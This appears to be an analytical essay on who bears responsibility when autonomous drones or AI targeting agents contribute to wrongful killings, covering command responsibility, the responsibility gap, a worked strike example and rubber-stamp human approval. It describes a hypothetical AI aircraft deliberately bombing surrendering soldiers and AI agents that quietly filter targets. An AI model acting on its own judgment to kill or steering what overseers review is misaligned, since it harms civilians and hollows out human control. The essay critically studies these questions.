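A Harpy searching empty desert is close to an instrument. "Agent" describes the brigade's drones better, because the software chooses which vehicle to hit and the commander has to plan for bad choices. The word doesn't give the drones any legal standing, so nobody can sue one for exceeding its instructions, as a client might sue a human agent.

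The Pentagon's Law of War Manual holds that distinction and proportionality bind people, not weapons, because an object can't have an obligation. Under a 2023 revision, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual*, "commanders and other decision-makers" have a duty to presume that people and objects are protected. The manual's position on weapons seems to rule out counting targeting software as one of those decision-makers.

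A brigade can plan as if its drones were agents even though the law treats them as instruments. Calling a drone a subordinate is riskier, because it encourages people to assign part of the blame to a machine that can't be held responsible.

### Command responsibility

Military law already has a doctrine for commanders whose forces commit crimes. Article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, makes commanders criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective command and control. This applies only if the commander failed to control the forces properly, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures against them. The United States has not joined the court, but it accepts a version of the doctrine.

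The article is hard to apply to a machine because it requires that someone else has committed a crime. War crimes generally require a guilty state of mind, which a drone doesn't have, so if the drone is the "subordinate", there is no crime that the commander failed to prevent. The duty to repress crimes or refer them for prosecution also makes little sense for software. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* adds that the doctrine assumes a relationship between individuals, and that controlling a subordinate differs in kind from controlling a weapon.

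By contrast, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) argue in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* that commanders can and should be accountable for AI systems, even highly autonomous ones, as "digital subordinates". This is attractive because the "should have known" standard would cover a commander who ignored warning signs, and most other war crimes law does not. The argument is reasonable as a proposal for changing the law but doubtful as a reading of the present text, because the statute bars judges from extending the definition of a crime by analogy.

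*Command Responsibility* (2021) makes more modest use of the doctrine, as a guide to design that an army could adopt without treating a drone as a soldier. It would require designs that let commanders understand a weapon's limits and explain them to their forces, restrict at least where and for how long it operates, and investigate why it did something unexpected.

Commanders can still be criminally responsible if Article 28 doesn't apply, because its opening words, which *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)* reproduces, preserve "other grounds of criminal responsibility". A commander who sends a drone to kill shoppers in a market commits the crime directly, just as if he had used a rifle. If a drone crew keeps attacking the market and the brigade commander ignores it, Article 28 applies in the ordinary way, because the crew are human subordinates.

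Carelessness is harder to prosecute as a war crime. The International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, while the tribunal that tried Galić held that recklessness, but not negligence, was enough to convict someone of attacking civilians. National military law can punish a careless officer for dereliction of duty. Victims may be able to sue a manufacturer, though American law protects contractors who followed precise government specifications and disclosed the dangers they knew about. A state can also owe compensation for a breach by its forces even if no individual is guilty.

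### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is justly responsible:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose what to do.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to its operator by specifying how it will behave. The operator answers for the results if it behaves that way, and the maker if it doesn't.
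3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither maker nor operator can predict its behaviour.
4. In some cases, therefore, neither has enough control to be justly responsible.

One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, which costs the firm a lot of money. The maker might be able to prove that the lift will eventually minimise average waiting times, but couldn't have predicted this delay.

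Engineers can stop the brigade's classifier from learning in flight, which weakens the third premise. Matthias would answer that makers lose some control even over a fixed neural network, because they can test it but can't read what it has learned. His view of statistics is more doubtful. He says in a footnote that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't help to decide who is responsible, because it doesn't rule out errors. But people are often responsible for risks they knew only as odds. A commander who launches knowing that one flagged vehicle in three is harmless can hardly escape blame on the grounds that nobody could say which one.

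Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used the gap to argue against deploying such weapons. He imagined an aircraft under AI control that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument has five steps:

1. A war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Combatants owe their enemies at least this much respect, and the families of the dead are entitled to an answer.
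2. The programmers aren't responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and an autonomous weapon can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged.
3. Once the weapon really chooses its own targets, it is unfair to blame the officer who sent it, whose orders influence its actions but don't determine them.
4. The machine isn't responsible, because people couldn't punish it unless it could suffer in a way that they took seriously.
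5. Nobody can therefore be justly held responsible, so using the weapon is unethical.

Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who makes choices that no officer controls but is too young to be held responsible for them. The comparison partly weakens his argument, because people do blame officers for sending children to fight. In its first conviction, in 2012, the International Criminal Court found a Congolese militia leader guilty of recruiting and using child soldiers. That made him responsible for sending them, though not for everyone they killed. Much of the dispute is about whether responsibility for deployment is enough.

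His argument also covers fewer weapons than the paper's title suggests. He grants that existing autonomous weapons are like long-range artillery, where the officer who fires accepts the risk that a shell will go astray. The gap arises only when machines act on something like their own beliefs and values, and he leaves that boundary vague. The brigade's drones are probably on the artillery side.

#### Replies

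Armed forces generally prefer to hold the commander responsible. Part of Sparrow's second step supports this, because if a maker's warning passes responsibility to whoever deploys the weapon, that person has accepted a known risk. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, go further and propose "blank check" responsibility, which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts in advance for whatever the machines do. This answers the complaint of unfairness, since the person agreed to it, and it gives them a reason to read the test results before accepting. But the proposal works better for securing resignations and apologies than for criminal trials, because a court can't convict someone of murder on the grounds that they volunteered for blame.

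Responsibility can also be shared among developers, testers, commanders and operators, but each may then blame the others. Sharing works best when everyone's duties are written down before an attack.

Ordinary war has responsibility gaps too. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found several causes but no single person to blame. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. Matthias himself describes a case in which a technician loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay, nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost.

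Sparrow accepts that such accidents happen. He objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, so a few examples from older wars don't refute him. They do show that an occasional gap in responsibility isn't enough to condemn a weapon.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also rejects the argument, along with the argument from right reasons. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* contests the objection that there would be nobody suitable to punish. Scrapping or retraining a drone could prevent a repeat, but the victim's family would probably see it more as maintenance than as punishment.

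### A strike that keeps to its limits

Suppose the brigade commander sends drones against tanks in four square kilometres of farmland in August. The drones may make up to three attacks in half an hour, on any vehicles that the classifier flags. In tests, the classifier wrongly flagged no more than one in 1,000 harmless vehicles. With 22.5 harmless vehicles expected in the area, the commander accepts a risk of about 0.02 wrong attacks on average.

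A drone hits a combine harvester and kills a farmer and his two daughters. It had kept to its criteria and to every limit. Three of the vehicles in the area were harvesters, which were missing from the tests, and the classifier flags 40% of harvesters. The expected number of false alarms was really

3 × 0.4 + 19.5 × 0.001 ≈ 1.2,

more than 50 times the commander's estimate.

| Person | What they knew | What they didn't know |
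|---|---|---|
| Developer | The training images included no harvesters | Where and when the brigade would use the drones |
| Tester | The trials covered only cars, lorries and tractors | That anyone would launch during the harvest |
| Commander | The weapon had passed its tests "on farmland", and it was August | Which vehicles the tests covered |
| Operator | A harvester was working inside the boundary at launch | That the classifier could mistake it for a tank |

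The strike was probably not a war crime, because nobody intended it to kill the family or knew that it would. But these four people together knew enough to prevent the deaths.

How much blame each deserves depends on what they passed on. If the tester's report listed the vehicles and the commander didn't read it, the commander fails the "reasonable commander" test. If a headquarters summary cut the list to "passed on farmland", whoever wrote the summary is mostly at fault. A tester who never recorded the omission is more to blame than either. An operator who watched the drone turn towards the harvester and could have stopped it over the radio link had a duty to try. If the link was jammed, the operator could do nothing after launch.

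A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 keeps development teams fully accountable for code that AI generates or modifies, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. People must review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software. That record could help investigators discover that the data contained no harvesters. However, being accountable under a department's instruction is very different from being liable in court.

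An army could close much of this gap by making one officer responsible for comparing the list of tested vehicles with the traffic expected in the area. That officer would have both pieces of information and be accountable for the comparison. The gap should also shrink after the first accident, since a commander who has read about one accident with a harvester would have no excuse for another. The Cove proposes suitable records for strikes that AI recommends. Units would log the model, its confidence, how people verified the target and any doubts about the training data, and senior headquarters would collect the results.

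Some deaths would still be nobody's fault. If the enemy had secretly painted the harvester with a pattern that fooled the classifier, and competent testers had looked for such patterns and found none, it might be wrong to punish anyone. The state could still investigate and pay the victim's family.

### AI agents on a commander's staff

An AI system can influence who is killed without controlling a weapon. Just Security describes "agentic warfare", an idea from the company Scale AI, in which AI agents work alongside staff officers, combine incoming data and propose courses of action. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the department was building "an interoperable network of AI agents" that would keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision, NDTV reports. Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи* cites a Washington Post report that American forces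 had already used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

Such an agent has no firing authority, but it can determine what the commander considers. If it ranks 300 possible targets and the commander looks at the top 40, it has in effect rejected the other 260. Human staff officers filter information too, but a commander can ask them what they left out, and they can face consequences for a misleading briefing. Sparrow raised this problem in 2007, using the example of a fighter pilot who relies on a computer to label aircraft as friend or foe. If the label is wrong, the pilot's approval doesn't settle who is responsible.

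Approval becomes a formality when the officer's answer no longer depends on the facts. Suppose the agent proposes 300 strikes a day and one officer has ten hours to review them, or two minutes each. If checking a target against independent intelligence takes 15 minutes, the officer can check 40 and has to take the rest on trust. If a tenth of the proposals are wrong and the officer rejects three a day, 27 of the 30 mistakes are approved even when all three rejections are correct.

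The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Israel's Lavender system. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that people relied heavily on its target lists and spent little time on each approval. The Cove mentions reports that each review took about 20 seconds. The Israeli military replied that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, which helps analysts and doesn't replace them, and it called the figures baseless. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without records of what the approving officers saw and how often they rejected a target.

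To stop approval from becoming a formality, The Cove suggests that the operator read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model and the source of the data, and that the commander acknowledge each one. This could easily become another ritual, because nobody can tell from hearing "0.94" whether the target is a school. The Cove also proposes a better check, in which the legal adviser is asked whether the target would be lawful on the evidence held "independent of the AI". Some of that evidence could come from other software. Targeting experts told Bloomberg, in the report NDTV carried, that an automated check against public maps could flag anomalies for a person to review.

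The approving officer must also be free to refuse. The Cove ends with a reminder to Australian officers that they can say no, but officers who expect to have to explain every refusal, and never an approval, will get into the habit of approving.

International rules may not require even a formal check. According to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which also relays The Washington Post, American and Russian negotiators had a clause removed from the UN draft on autonomous weapons in September 2026 that would have required a person to verify AI-selected targets before a strike. They also removed requirements that systems operate "predictably" and "reliably". These requirements matter for responsibility as well as safety, because it is fairer to hold a commander responsible for a weapon that behaves predictably.

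The Pentagon's new targeting doctrine makes commanders responsible whatever automated tools they use. That is a good rule for a commander who controls the pace of the work, but it is harsh on a junior officer who has two minutes per target. Blaming only that officer would repeat the unfairness that Sparrow described. The superior who assigned one person 300 targets a day could have worked out beforehand how little time that left for each one, and should answer for the mistakes that nobody had time to catch.
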